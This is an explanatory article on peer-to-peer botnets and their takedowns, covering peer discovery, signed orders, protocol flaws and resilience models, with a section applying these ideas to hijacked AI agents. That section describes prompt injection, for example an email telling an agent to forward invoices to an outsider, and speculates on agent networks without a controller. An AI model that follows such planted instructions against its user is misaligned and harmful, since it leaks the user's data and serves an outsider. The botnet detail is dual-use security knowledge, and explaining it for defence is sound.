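# Peer-to-peer botnets, their takedowns, and what they imply for networks of hijacked AI agents

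## Botnets, command servers and hijacked agents

A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software that makes them follow orders from someone other than their owners. Each infected computer is a bot, and the person or group giving the orders is the operator. In the simplest botnets, the bots fetch their orders from a command server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the main channel for orders runs between the bots themselves, so it has no central server for the police to seize. A similar problem may arise with AI agents, which are programs that use language models to act on a person's behalf, because text planted in what an agent reads can make it work for someone else.

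The owners of infected computers typically don't know that anything is wrong, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The botnet's operator gains the use of their internet connections and access to whatever they type. *SoK*, a study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues of the main peer-to-peer botnets of 2007 to 2012, lists spam, password theft, fraudulent clicks on advertisements and Bitcoin mining among the uses. Some operators install other criminals' malware on the bots for a fee. Others run denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of machines send a website so much traffic that it stops responding.

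Storm, an early peer-to-peer botnet, mostly sent spam. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) reports that Storm at times accounted for more than a tenth of the spam the researchers collected at decoy addresses. Gameover Zeus targeted bank accounts. Its malware added fields to the web pages victims saw, to collect their card numbers and security codes. *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS* (Stone-Gross, 2012) describes how the gang then moved the money out and used a separate denial-of-service botnet against the bank, partly to keep customers from logging in and noticing the theft.

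Sality, the longest-lived of these networks, could by itself only install other programs. For its last eight years, the main program it installed watched the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the operator's own. CrowdStrike estimates in *Peer Pressure* (2026) that this brought in at least $150,000.

### Three layouts

In the older botnets that Holz and colleagues describe, the attacker sets up a single chat server and posts commands in a channel that every bot joins and obeys. A web server also works, with the bots checking it at intervals for new commands. An operator with a thousand bots can post one line and have them all sending the same email soon afterwards. He can also see how many bots he has and where they are, an advantage that *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) attributes to centralized designs.

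This design is weak because every copy of the malware must contain a way to find the server. Researchers capture a copy, study it and join the channel with their own client. Once they identify the server, the police or the hosting company can take it offline. The malware stays on the thousand computers, but no new orders arrive.

**Tiers of servers.** An operator can put layers of machines between himself and the bots. Waledac, a spam botnet that appeared in December 2008, had central servers at the top, which supplied commands and spam templates. A middle layer of routers relayed these to the worker bots at the bottom, which made up most of the network. Anyone who captured a worker would find the routers first and would still have to trace the servers behind them. (Rossow and colleagues count Waledac among the peer-to-peer botnets all the same, because its workers reached the routers through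 a peer-to-peer network. Real botnets often mix the layouts.)

Emotet is a tiered botnet. Its bots fetched orders from an outer layer of servers with more servers behind it, and the 2021 police operation targeted those servers.

In a **peer-to-peer** botnet, each bot stores a peer list, which contains the addresses of some other bots, and regularly checks with them for new commands. The operator only has to give a command to one or a few bots anywhere in the network. The command then spreads from neighbour to neighbour until every bot has it, a process that *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how malware receives commands, describes as flooding.

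Suppose the operator of six bots, A to F, gives an order to A. B and C have A on their lists and get the order at their next check. D and E have never contacted A, but they have B on their lists, and F has C on its list, so after two rounds all six bots have the order. If the police then confiscate A, the other five still have the order, and the operator can give the next one to D, provided that the remaining lists still connect the bots.

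In March 2012, Microsoft obtained a court order to seize 147 web domains and a number of servers used by several botnets, including some built on the older, centralized versions of Zeus. Stone-Gross reports that the action had no effect on the peer-to-peer version.

A peer-to-peer botnet can still have servers. Rossow and colleagues classified Sality as purely peer-to-peer, but Storm and Gameover Zeus as hybrids. Storm's bots searched the peer network for the addresses of control machines, then connected to those machines to receive orders. Gameover Zeus sent stolen data through a changing set of bots to collection points outside the peer network. Shutting down such central components usually achieved little, because the operator could use the peer network to direct the bots to replacements. Storm therefore had no single fixed command machine whose loss would have ended the botnet.

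### Firewalls and address translation

The example with six bots assumed that any bot can contact any other. On the real internet most of them cannot.

A home router usually has one public address, which all the computers and phones in the house share. Each device also has a private address, which outside machines can't use to reach it. When a laptop opens a connection to a website, the router replaces the laptop's address with its own and records the connection so that it can pass the reply back to the right device. This is called network address translation, or NAT. If an outside machine tries to start a connection, the router has no matching record and normally drops the traffic. A firewall has much the same effect because its rules allow outgoing connections and block incoming ones that no device inside requested.

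Home routers do not interfere with a botnet that has a command server, because the bots always start the connection. In a peer-to-peer botnet, however, two bots that are both behind home routers cannot ordinarily connect to each other, so they depend on the minority of bots that anyone can reach from the open internet. CrowdStrike calls these super peers, and in Sality they formed the backbone of the network.

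The minority of bots that can be reached directly can be small. In 2012 Stone-Gross and his team at Dell SecureWorks ran a program that collected peer lists from Gameover Zeus bots for about eleven weeks. It gathered 678,205 distinct bot identifiers but connected to only 99,572 of them, or 14.7 per cent. The others were behind a firewall, a proxy or NAT, or their owners had switched them off. Across the botnets that Rossow and colleagues studied, between 60 and 87 per cent of the machines they enumerated were behind such a barrier.

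By contrast, Holz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of the machines in Overnet, the file-sharing network that Storm first used, accepted direct contact. That figure includes ordinary file-sharers as well as bots, so it is a poor guide to Storm itself. Storm also used a feature of many home routers that lets a program on the home network open the router to incoming connections.

Like the operator, defenders cannot contact the hidden majority of bots and have to wait for those bots to contact them. Routers also don't reliably keep malware out. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes how Kimwolf, a recent botnet, spread to devices inside home networks.

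### AI agents, prompt injection and hijacking

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. A program gives the model the user's task and a description of the tools. The model replies with a request, for instance to open a web page. The program opens the page and adds its contents to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The model usually runs on the servers of the company that offers it, the model provider, while the tools work on the user's files and accounts.

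Prompt injection works because the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page both reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which text it should treat as instructions. An attacker therefore writes an instruction into something the agent is likely to read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's email, and one message ends with an instruction to forward all recent invoices to an outside address. If the model follows it, the attacker gets the invoices without using a password or installing malware. Developers train models to disregard such instructions and filter the text that reaches them, which makes these attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out.

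A hijacked agent is one that somebody deployed for a legitimate user and that now follows planted instructions. An agent that reads such instructions but ignores them is not hijacked, nor is one that misunderstands its own user. The hijacking may last for a single action, or much longer if the instructions end up in a file or stored memory that the agent rereads at the start of each session. Like a bot, a hijacked agent works for someone other than its owner. But a bot runs fixed code, whereas a model has to interpret the planted text, and two agents may interpret it differently. Most agents also need the model provider's servers at every step, and ordinary bots have no such dependence.

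### Having no server and having no controller

A network without a command server can still have a controller, meaning whoever or whatever sets its aims. The absence of a command server only affects how orders travel. Storm, Gameover Zeus and Sality had no single command server, but each had a human operator.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Peter Levashov controlled and operated the Storm, Waledac and Kelihos botnets. Spanish authorities arrested him in Barcelona in April 2017, and he pleaded guilty in the United States the following year. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) also announced the indictment of Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian national, as an administrator of Gameover Zeus. The department identified no suspect in its announcement about Sality, but it described the bots as under the control of "the Sality operator".

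Sality is the most instructive of the three because so much of it ran without attention. The malware copied itself into other program files and spread through shared folders and removable drives, so new infections kept appearing without any action by the operator. The bots also maintained their own peer lists. But nothing in Sality's code could decide what to attack, so a person had to choose the targets. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the botnet distributed a program that flooded a Ukrainian web forum where people were discussing the offensive against Kharkiv. In September 2023 it attacked a Russian cryptocurrency exchange with a program that somebody had compiled seconds before uploading it, which CrowdStrike reads as a possible sign of a personal grudge.

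A network without a controller would go a step further, because its members would have to arrive at their own aims and divide up the work without outside instruction. This makes no sense for a Sality bot, but it is at least conceivable for AI agents, since a language model can propose a plan and respond to another model's proposal. Agents could do this on a shared board, meaning any place, such as a wiki page or a folder, where they leave messages for one another. Such a network might depend on the server that hosts the wiki page and still have no controller, whereas Gameover Zeus had a controller but did not depend on a central server.

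Hijacked agents do not automatically count as having no controller. If a thousand agents follow the same planted text, the person who wrote it has set their aims and is their controller, even if he sends nothing more. Cases are harder to judge when agents have reworked their instructions so often, or added so much of their own, that the original writer's aims no longer explain what they do.

Most botnet takedowns cut the bots off from their operator, which works because the operator is their only source of new tasks. This would not work against a network that made up its own tasks, because it would have no operator.

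### Four networks in order of date

- **Storm (2007).** The first Storm email known to Holz and colleagues arrived on 29 December 2006, with good wishes for the new year and a copy of the malware attached. The botnet took shape in January 2007.
- **Gameover Zeus (2011 to 2014).** Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, in *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, date the split from the centralized Zeus to September 2011; Stone-Gross has researchers first identifying the new version that October. US authorities announced its disruption in June 2014.
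- **Emotet (disrupted 2021).** This is the only one of the four with tiers of command servers.
- **Sality (disrupted 31 August 2026).** The malware dates from 2003 and its peer-to-peer version from early 2008. At its peak the operator had access to as many as a million machines, by the Europol account in The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). CrowdStrike puts the number at the time of the operation at over 15,000, and the malware remains on those machines until someone removes it.

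## How bots without a server find each other and receive orders

By 2006, Sality was downloading further programs from a few fixed web addresses stored in the malware. Once defenders blocked those addresses, a newly infected machine was useless to the operator. In *Sality*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, Falliere (2011) says this weakness prompted the switch to a peer-to-peer design. The makers of Gameover Zeus apparently had a similar motive. Andriesse and colleagues point out that defenders were by then routinely tracking and blocking the command servers of the older Zeus.

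Without a fixed server, a bot must start with the address of at least one other bot and replace addresses as machines go offline. It receives orders through other victims' computers, so it needs a way to check that they came from the operator.

### First contact

A new bot's first addresses come with the malware. When Storm infected a computer, it saved a configuration file that listed other members of the network. Each entry had an identifying number, an internet address and a port, the number that directs incoming traffic to a particular program.

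Sality carries a list of up to 1,000 addresses inside the program files it infects. When the malware first runs on a computer, it copies the list there and keeps that copy up to date. Whenever it infects another file, it includes the current version of the list. If a bot infects a game on a USB stick in March and somebody runs the game on a different computer in June, the new bot starts with the addresses from March and can join the network if at least one of them still works. A bot with an empty list stops infecting files. Falliere notes that this makes sense, since a new bot without any addresses could not download anything for the operator.

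A bot can also find others without a list. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes how Conficker C, a worm that used a peer-to-peer channel as a backup, found other infected machines by scanning the internet.

Anyone who captures a copy of Storm or Sality also gets its list of addresses, but these belong only to other infected computers, and the botnet can keep running without any one of them.

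### Storm's meeting places

Storm's bots found their orders through Overnet, an existing file-sharing network. File-sharers have much the same problem as bots, since someone who wants a song must find out, without a central index, which of many thousands of strangers has it. Overnet solved this with a distributed hash table, an index of which each member stores a small part.

Every member of Overnet has a random 128-bit identifier. The network also converts whatever people search for into a number of the same length, called a key. Members whose identifiers are close to a key store the entries for it, so a search for the key has to reach those members.

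Overnet measures closeness by XOR distance. To calculate it, compare the two numbers bit by bit, write 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and read the result as a number. Holz and colleagues give an example with four bits:

1011 XOR 0111 = 1100, which is 12.

The first bit counts for eight and the last for only one, so numbers that begin with the same bits are close together. Consecutive numbers can still be far apart. The XOR distance between 1000 (eight) and 0111 (seven) is 1111, or 15, the largest possible with four bits.

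Now suppose that member 1011 wants the entry for key 0111. Each member stores many contacts with identifiers close to its own and only a few far away, so 1011 may have just one contact that begins with 0. The search could go like this:

| Member contacted | XOR with the key 0111 | Distance | Leading bits shared with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | 0101 | 5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 0010 | 2 | 2 |
| 0110 | 0001 | 1 | 3 |

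Member 0010 replies with the address of 0101, which replies with the address of 0110. The search ends when no reply gives the address of a closer member. In practice, each searcher contacts three members at a time because some will have gone offline. For the same reason, Overnet stored each entry on twenty members, and the publisher renewed it at intervals.

Storm used this index to put bots in contact with their operator. Each bot calculated a search key from the day's date and a random number between 0 and 31, which gave 32 possible keys a day. The operator had the same formula, so he could calculate the keys in advance and make sure entries were waiting under them. Neither side needed the other's address. Holz and colleagues compare the keys to mailboxes that both sides have agreed on.

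The scheme fails if a bot has the wrong date, so Storm set the clock of each infected computer from an internet time service.

Holz and colleagues checked the scheme by finding the formula in the malware's code and by repeatedly running the bot on a clean test computer and recording the key it searched for. Over five days in October 2007, these runs produced 32 keys a day, and no key appeared on more than one day. The researchers could also collect keys for future days by setting the computer's clock forward. Across Overnet, they saw bots publish entries under roughly 1,000 keys a day. Since one copy of Storm used only 32 a day, there must have been many versions in circulation.

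The entries looked like listings for video files, with a name ending in ".mpg" and a size. Two numbers in the listing appear to have encoded the address and port of a control node, though the researchers had not worked out the conversion. The bot then connected directly to the control node and received its orders from it, such as a spam template and a list of recipients.

Several more machines stood between this control node and the operator. SecureWorks (2008) describes five levels. A master web server at the top was hidden behind a proxy (a machine that passes traffic on for another). Further proxies below that one also listened to the traffic on Overnet. The bots on the fourth level could be reached by anyone on the internet, and they relayed requests upwards for the bots at the bottom, which sent the spam. Holz and colleagues saw only bots with public addresses publishing entries on Overnet,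 which fits this description. A bot that followed an entry would therefore often have reached another victim's computer first.

In October 2007 Storm began moving to its own network, which the researchers called Stormnet. It worked like Overnet, except that the bots scrambled every message with a 40-byte key. The Register's *The balkanization of Storm Worm botnets* (2007) reported that this split the botnet into smaller networks, because a bot without the right key could not read the messages. The key shut out ordinary file-sharers, but not researchers who had a copy of the malware. Holz and colleagues were exploring Stormnet by December.

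### Keeping the peer list up to date

Bots constantly drop out of the network because people switch off their infected computers, carry laptops to work or remove the malware. In Storm, a bot announced itself by sending others a short message, and any bot that received it added the sender to its contacts. Bots in Gameover Zeus and Sality were more selective about which contacts they added.

Each **Gameover Zeus** bot had a 20-byte identifier, calculated from the computer's Windows name and the serial label of its first hard drive. A computer that was cleaned and later reinfected therefore had the same identifier as before. Every 30 minutes, the bot checked whether the peers on its list still responded. To get more addresses, it sent a peer a request that named a target identifier. The peer replied with up to ten entries from its own list, choosing those closest to the target by XOR distance.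 Gameover Zeus used XOR distance only to choose these entries, and did not store orders under keys as Storm did.

A bot could also learn about peers from their requests. If it had fewer than 50 peers, it added any unfamiliar machine that sent it a message. If the sender's identifier was already on the list, the bot updated the address stored with it. This kept peers reachable when their addresses changed. Rossow and colleagues found that, on average, 19 per cent of the identifiers appeared at more than one internet address within a day, partly because internet providers assign new addresses and partly, they think, because people move their laptops around. But anyone could send a message with another bot's identifier and so replace that bot's address on the list.

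Several rules limited how many false addresses an outsider could plant. No single reply could change more than ten entries, and the half-hourly checks removed machines that did not respond properly. The bots also automatically blacklisted any address that sent requests too often. Rossow and colleagues had to slow down their own survey of the network to avoid being blacklisted.

A Sality bot keeps a list of only super peers, the bots that others can reach. A new bot cannot tell by itself whether it is reachable, so it has another bot test it. It sends a super peer an announcement containing the port it is listening on, and the super peer tries to contact it there. If that works, the super peer adds the new bot to its list, and the new bot stops sending announcements. Most bots are behind a router and fail the test. In the versions that Falliere studied, these bots kept sending announcements.

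(The port varies from one machine to the next because Sality derives it from the computer's name. One version multiplied the codes of the first and last characters and added 2,199. A computer named "PC" would listen on port 80 × 67 + 2,199 = 7,559.)

Every 40 minutes the bot contacts all the super peers on its list and updates a score for each, named "goodcount" in the malware's code. The score rises by one point for a correct response and falls if the response is missing or garbled. At the end of the round, the bot discards any peer whose score has fallen to −30, but only if the list has at least 500 entries. Some older versions had no minimum, and Falliere points out that a bot could have deleted its whole list.

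These numbers make the list slow to change. A peer with a score of zero that goes offline for good stays on the list for 30 rounds, or 20 hours, so a computer that is off overnight keeps its place. A peer with a score of 100 is removed only after missing 130 checks in a row, which takes more than three and a half days.

The scores also protect the list from false entries. A bot with fewer than 980 peers requests more, but each super peer sends only one address at a time, picked at random from the entries with a score above zero. If someone gives a bot the address of a machine that doesn't exist, that address will never earn a point, so the bot will never pass it on. The false address can't replace a working peer either, because new entries replace only those with negative scores. Forged messages can't lower a good peer's score, because a bot changes scores only after contacting a peer itself.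 Bots also don't share their scores, so there is no common ranking to tamper with.

Falliere concluded that no single hostile peer could seriously damage the Sality network, but he left open what a group of hostile super peers might achieve. A machine earns a high score just by being online and responding correctly, which defenders can do as well as any bot. Rossow and colleagues' machines earned high scores by following Sality's rules exactly, and the bots then passed the machines' addresses on to others.

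### How an order spreads

In Sality, an order is usually a URL pack, which is a numbered list of web addresses from which the bots download programs. Bots exchange these packs during the same 40-minute rounds. When a bot contacts a super peer, it first sends the number of its newest pack. Whichever of the two has the newer pack then sends it to the other.

For example, Falliere shows pack 147, which was on the network in April 2011. Suppose the operator then gives pack 148 to one super peer. Within 40 minutes, every running bot that has that super peer on its list should have the new pack. In the next round, each of these bots contacts all the other super peers it knows, possibly several hundred, and gives them pack 148 if they are still on 147. Even bots behind home routers help spread the order this way.

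The packs still lead to ordinary web servers, some of them hacked and some maintained by the operator. CrowdStrike published the last packs before the 2026 operation, which mostly point to files named as images or PDF documents. If one of these sites disappeared, the operator could send out a new pack with other addresses. Version 4 of Sality, which appeared in late 2010, also let the bots do without websites, because super peers could send each other the programs themselves in what CrowdStrike calls file packs.

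Stone-Gross explains that the older Zeus relied on central servers to distribute settings and new versions of the malware, and to collect stolen data. In Gameover Zeus, the peer-to-peer version, bots could fetch orders and updates from their neighbours and also send them on unprompted. Stolen data travelled from the victims to the operator through a changing set of bots that acted as proxies, and the bots exchanged information about which proxies were in use. An investigator watching a victim's traffic would have seen the computer connect to another infected machine.

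### Proof that an order is genuine

If bots obeyed any order from a neighbour, anyone who joined the network could take it over. Gameover Zeus and Sality prevented this with digital signatures. The operator keeps a private key secret, and every bot contains the matching public key. To sign an order, the operator's software reduces it to a short fingerprint and uses the private key to calculate a signature from that fingerprint. The bot makes its own fingerprint of the order it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. If someone has changed even one letter of the order, the check fails. Researchers can easily extract the public key from a captured bot, but they can't sign orders with it.

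A bot can safely accept an order from any machine, because the signature shows whether the operator wrote it.

Encryption alone did not offer this protection. Most of the botnets that Rossow and colleagues studied encrypted their messages, but researchers could always find the method and any keys by taking the malware apart. Gameover Zeus encrypted its messages without a secret key, combining each byte with the one before it by XOR, from the end of the message to the beginning. This left the first byte unchanged, so anyone could use it to recover the second, then use the second to recover the third, and so on.

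A signature remains valid after the order is out of date, so somebody could record an old order and send it again. To prevent this, Sality includes a number in the signed part of each pack, and a bot installs only a pack with a higher number than its current one. Gameover Zeus had no comparable protection for its commands, so Rossow and colleagues list it as open to replay, meaning an outsider could repeat a genuine command but not write a new one.

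Version 3 of Sality had a more serious gap, because it checked the signature on the list of web addresses but did not check the programs it downloaded from them. Anyone who gained control of one of the websites could put a different program there, and the bots would run it. Falliere thought this could give a government or a rival gang control of the entire botnet. In version 4, the operator signed the programs as well.

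But the operator could not simply upgrade the old network. Sality infects program files, and CrowdStrike explains that a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. Each infected file also contains the public key, so Falliere reasons that a new key means a new network. He suspects that version 2 may have died out because somebody had obtained its private key. Version 3 was still running alongside version 4 in August 2026, about fifteen years after he described the flaw.

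**Storm** did not sign its orders. It had only a very weak password check. When a bot connected to a control node, the node sent it a four-byte number. The bot combined this number with a secret number by XOR and sent back the result. The secret was stored in the malware, but anyone listening could easily calculate it without a copy by XORing the two numbers sent. In a four-bit example, if the node sends 1010 and the secret is 0110, the bot returns 1100. A listener can then calculate 1010 XOR 1100, which gives the secret, 0110.

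The check also tested only the bot, not the control node, which Softpedia describes as one of Storm's major weaknesses. According to Virus Bulletin's *Researchers crack into Storm botnet* (2009), German academics who had decoded the protocol believed they could pose as a control server and issue any command. Storm's developers did know about public-key cryptography, since SecureWorks found that they used it to encode the list of controllers.

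### Signed orders and open membership

| | Storm | Gameover Zeus | Sality |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bots find peers | List in a configuration file, then searches in Overnet or Stormnet | Peer list, with up to ten new entries per reply | List inside each infected file, then one new super peer per reply |
| Are peers authenticated? | No; bots only answer a weak challenge from the control node | No; a blacklist and regular checks limit abuse | No; peers gain or lose reputation by their responses |
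| Are orders authenticated? | No | Yes, by signature, but old commands can be replayed | Yes, by signature and number; version 3 does not check the downloaded programs |
| Fallback if the peer network fails | None | Fixed addresses, then a domain generation algorithm | None built in, though programs installed earlier could restore contact |

None of the three had a way to distinguish a real bot from an imitation. Symantec says one of its researchers worked out Sality's message format from the malware and set out to write a client that would join the network as a peer. The client didn't need the operator's signature, because peers don't have to sign anything.

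This gap would be hard to close. Rossow and colleagues argue that secure authentication of peers would require a central authority that every bot trusts, and that this conflicts with the way these networks organize themselves. Sality, for instance, gains a new member whenever somebody opens an infected file, without the operator's approval. If the operator put a password in the malware, everyone with a copy would have it, as happened with Storm. Even if he issued a separate credential to each new bot, researchers could get one by infecting a computer of their own.

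Signing orders is much easier because only one person has to do it, and his private key can stay on his computer. Defenders could join Gameover Zeus or Sality, read the traffic and get their addresses into other bots' peer lists, but without that key they could not sign an order telling the bots to remove the malware.

The signature also makes these networks more dependent on their operator than their layout suggests. If Sality's operator had lost his private keys, the bots would have kept checking their peers every 40 minutes and passing around the last pack he signed, and newly infected machines would have kept joining them. But nobody, including the operator, could have given them new orders without exploiting the flaw in version 3.

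## How defenders map a peer-to-peer botnet and find its weak points

Defenders who cannot sign orders can still try to break the links that carry them. Owners and internet providers already clean infected machines as they find them, but a peer-to-peer botnet can lose most of its machines this way and still deliver orders to nearly all the rest.

### Removing machines at random

Suppose that orders can travel in either direction along any link between two bots. The operator can reach most of the botnet as long as most bots belong to one connected cluster. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, calculated what share of a network's members must disappear at random before that cluster breaks into small pieces:

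f = 1 − 1/(k − 1)

Here k is the mean of the squared number of links per member, divided by the mean number of links.

To derive the formula, suppose you follow a link picked at random. You are more likely to reach a well-connected bot, because more links lead there. On average, the bot you reach has k links. You arrived by one of them, so k − 1 lead onward. If a share f of the bots has disappeared, only (k − 1)(1 − f) of those links still lead to a bot. An order can spread through the network while this number is above one and soon dies out when it is below one, so the threshold is the value of f at which it equals one.

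In a random network, every pair of bots is equally likely to have a link. If bots have ten links on average, the number varies from bot to bot, so its mean square is 110 instead of 100. This gives k = 110/10 = 11 and f = 1 − 1/10, or 90 per cent. Defenders facing 100,000 such bots would have to clean about 90,000 of them. After they had cleaned half, the remaining bots would still have five links each on average, and nearly all of them would still be in one cluster. The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives a shorter formula for random networks, f = 1 − 1/(average number of links).

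The formula holds for very large networks with randomly placed links, where closed loops are rare near the threshold. Botnets fit this only roughly. Bots learn addresses from their neighbours, so two neighbours of the same bot often know each other, and a bot behind a home router can open connections to other bots but not accept them. The formula also holds only if nobody repairs the network, but bots constantly replace lost peers and the malware infects new machines. In Gameover Zeus, Rossow and colleagues saw up to 25,000 new infections a day.

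### Removing the best-connected machines

Random removal works even less well if a few bots have most of the links. Suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 bots have two links each and the other 1,000 have 802 each. The average is still ten, but k is now about 644, and the threshold rises to 99.8 per cent. Random cleaning mostly removes bots with two links, which hardly affects the connections between the remaining bots.

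But defenders who know which 1,000 bots are the hubs can remove just those, which make up only 1 per cent of the machines. About four in five of the other bots' links led to a hub, so the remaining bots have 0.4 links each on average, and the network breaks into disconnected pieces.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, removed nodes one at a time from maps of real networks, starting with the best connected. A map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each representing a separately run network, broke into fragments after about 3 per cent were removed. A sample of 325,729 web pages did so after 6.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues estimate that more than 99 per cent of the internet's nodes would have to be removed at random to have the same effect.

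(One of the simulations by Albert and colleagues doesn't fit the formula. They report that a random network with four links per node collapses after losing 28 per cent of its nodes, even at random. The formula gives 75 per cent and agrees with an older exact result, so their figure is probably too low.)

Targeted removal slows a botnet's orders even before the network breaks up. In *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), Cohen and colleagues show that paths between the remaining members become much longer near the threshold where the network breaks up. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the network's size when it is well connected, but with the square root near the threshold. For 10,000 bots with ten links each, the path would lengthen from roughly four steps to roughly a hundred. Each step in Sality can take 40 minutes, so an order that used to arrive within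 three hours might take almost three days. *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* argues that the 2001 thresholds are too high, which would make targeted removal even more effective.

Defenders don't need a complete list of hubs. *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* considers a network that random removal never breaks up. If an attacker can recognize each of the best-connected 1 per cent of nodes with a probability of only one in five, the share of nodes that must be removed to break up the network falls to about 25 per cent. However, it matters which hubs defenders miss. In simulations on an internet map, *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* found that overlooking the largest hub, which had 1,458 links in a network of about 6,500 nodes, made the attack far less efficient.

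### Super peers as hubs

Dagon and colleagues applied these models to botnets in *A Taxonomy of Botnet Structures* (2007). They compared possible layouts by the size of the largest connected cluster, which limits how many bots the operator can use, and by the length of the paths between bots. According to Yen and Reiter's *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies* (2012), Dagon and colleagues' measurements suggested that Nugache, a peer-to-peer botnet from 2006 that stole passwords, had a few hubs and many bots with few links.

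Home routers push a botnet towards such a layout because the bots behind them depend on super peers. If all the super peers disappeared, those bots would be cut off from one another even though nobody had acted against them directly.

Removing only some of the super peers may achieve little, though. Yen and Reiter simulated 5,000 bots that followed Waledac's rules for exchanging peers and found that well-connected bots tended to link to each other. Removing these hubs therefore does less damage to the rest of the network. The effect has a limit, because hubs that link almost only to each other have few links to other bots. When Yen and Reiter let bots replace lost neighbours with others nearby and removed 2 per cent of the bots at random, some networks ended up with shorter paths than before. The best targets in their simulations were well-connected bots whose neighbours had few links to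 each other, since those neighbours had the most trouble finding other routes.

Mapping a live botnet can also show that it has few weak points. *On the resilience of P2P-based botnet graphs* (2016) describes a two-week survey of Sality and of ZeroAccess, a botnet that installs other malware. Both networks were dense and withstood both targeted removal and random losses well. This makes sense for Sality, where a super peer may know hundreds of others. If every super peer had 500 random links, the threshold among them would be 99.8 per cent, and there would be no small group of hubs to target. The other bots still depend on the super peers, but defenders would have to remove almost all of them.

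### Crawlers and sensors

Defenders need a map of the botnet before they can find its super peers. They can make one with a crawler, a program that poses as a bot and requests other bots' peer lists. The crawler starts with the addresses in a captured copy of the malware, contacts each one, adds the addresses it receives to its queue, and continues until it finds no new ones. The resulting map shows which bots exist and which of them list each other as peers.

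A crawler can't find a bot that isn't on any other bot's list. In the earlier example with six bots, D and E had B on their lists, and F had C. If none of the other three listed D, E or F, a crawler would miss half the botnet. Even when a crawler gets the address of a bot behind a router, it can't contact the bot to confirm that the address is real.

The botnet's rules also affect how much a crawler finds. A Sality super peer gives out one address at a time, whereas the first version of ZeroAccess gave out its whole list. During a slow crawl, bots join, leave and change address, so the finished map may combine links that never existed at the same time. Bots may blacklist a fast crawler, as in Gameover Zeus. *BoobyTrap* (Karuppayah, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2016) describes ways to detect crawlers automatically, which a botnet's operator could also use.

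The other method is to use a sensor, a machine that joins the botnet as a reachable peer and gets its address into other bots' peer lists. Bots behind routers contact it during their regular checks, so it can count the machines a crawler can't reach. In some botnets it can also test them. When a hidden bot contacts the sensor, its router briefly lets replies through, and the sensor can send its own request through this opening. When Rossow and colleagues did this with the second version of ZeroAccess, 98 per cent of the bots that had contacted their sensor answered properly.

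A sensor misses bots that don't have its address, and that address takes time to spread. It also records only its own contacts, so it is poorly suited to finding links between other bots. Defenders who want to cut those links still need a crawler.

### Eleven botnets in November 2012

Rossow and colleagues used both methods in *SoK: P2PWNED* (2013), which covers every peer-to-peer botnet they knew to be active in November 2012. There were eleven, from four malware families: Gameover Zeus, two Sality networks, seven ZeroAccess networks and the third version of Kelihos, which mainly sent spam. They also analysed older botnets, including Storm, Waledac, Nugache and Miner, which used its bots to mine Bitcoin.

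Defenders can describe a botnet as a set of points joined by arrows. An arrow from bot B to bot A means that A is on B's peer list. The points are of three kinds: bots that others can contact, bots that can only contact others, and machines that are offline but still on a peer list. The number of arrows leaving a bot is the length of its peer list. The number of arrows arriving at a bot is the number of bots that know it, and therefore indicates how much it influences the spread of orders.

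Drawing links as arrows improves on the percolation formula, which treats every link as two-way and counts only the machines removed. Defenders can rarely remove a machine, but they can often change an arrow remotely, because bots accept new addresses from unknown machines. Rossow and colleagues describe attacks on a botnet's links as a series of arrows added, deleted or redirected. Forged orders don't fit this model, because they depend on each botnet's command protocol.

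To get the counts, they placed sensors in the seven botnets that used UDP, a protocol in which machines send each other packets without first setting up a connection. They waited three weeks for the sensors to become well known, then ran sensors and crawlers for the same 24 hours. The table gives the number of internet addresses found.

| Botnet | Addresses the crawler collected | Addresses that answered the crawler | Addresses that contacted the sensor | Sensor count divided by all crawled addresses |
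|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 | 40.8 |
| Sality version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 | 45.3 |
| Gameover Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 | 3.0 |
| ZeroAccess version 2 (four networks added together) | 1,154,329 | 278,531 | 1,403,749 | 1.2 |

An estimate of Sality's size based on the bots that answered a crawler would have been too low by a factor of more than 100, because Sality bots share only the addresses of super peers. ZeroAccess bots list addresses whether or not they are reachable, so the crawler found nearly as many as the sensor. Many of those addresses may have been false, since the sensors confirmed only 54 to 79 per cent of them, depending on the network. In all seven botnets, the sensor heard from at least 87 per cent of the addresses that had answered the crawler.

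These are counts of addresses, so a computer whose address changes during the day is counted twice. Gameover Zeus bots have fixed identifiers, so the size of this error could be checked. The sensor recorded about 140,000 identifiers behind 193,495 addresses. Sality bots don't normally share identifiers, so the Sality count may also be too high. Counts can also be too low, because several infected computers in one office can have the same address.

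The other four botnets used TCP, which requires a connection before any data is exchanged, and Rossow and colleagues had only crawler results for them. The largest count was 35,046 addresses, for one of the older ZeroAccess networks.

### Which botnets resisted sinkholing

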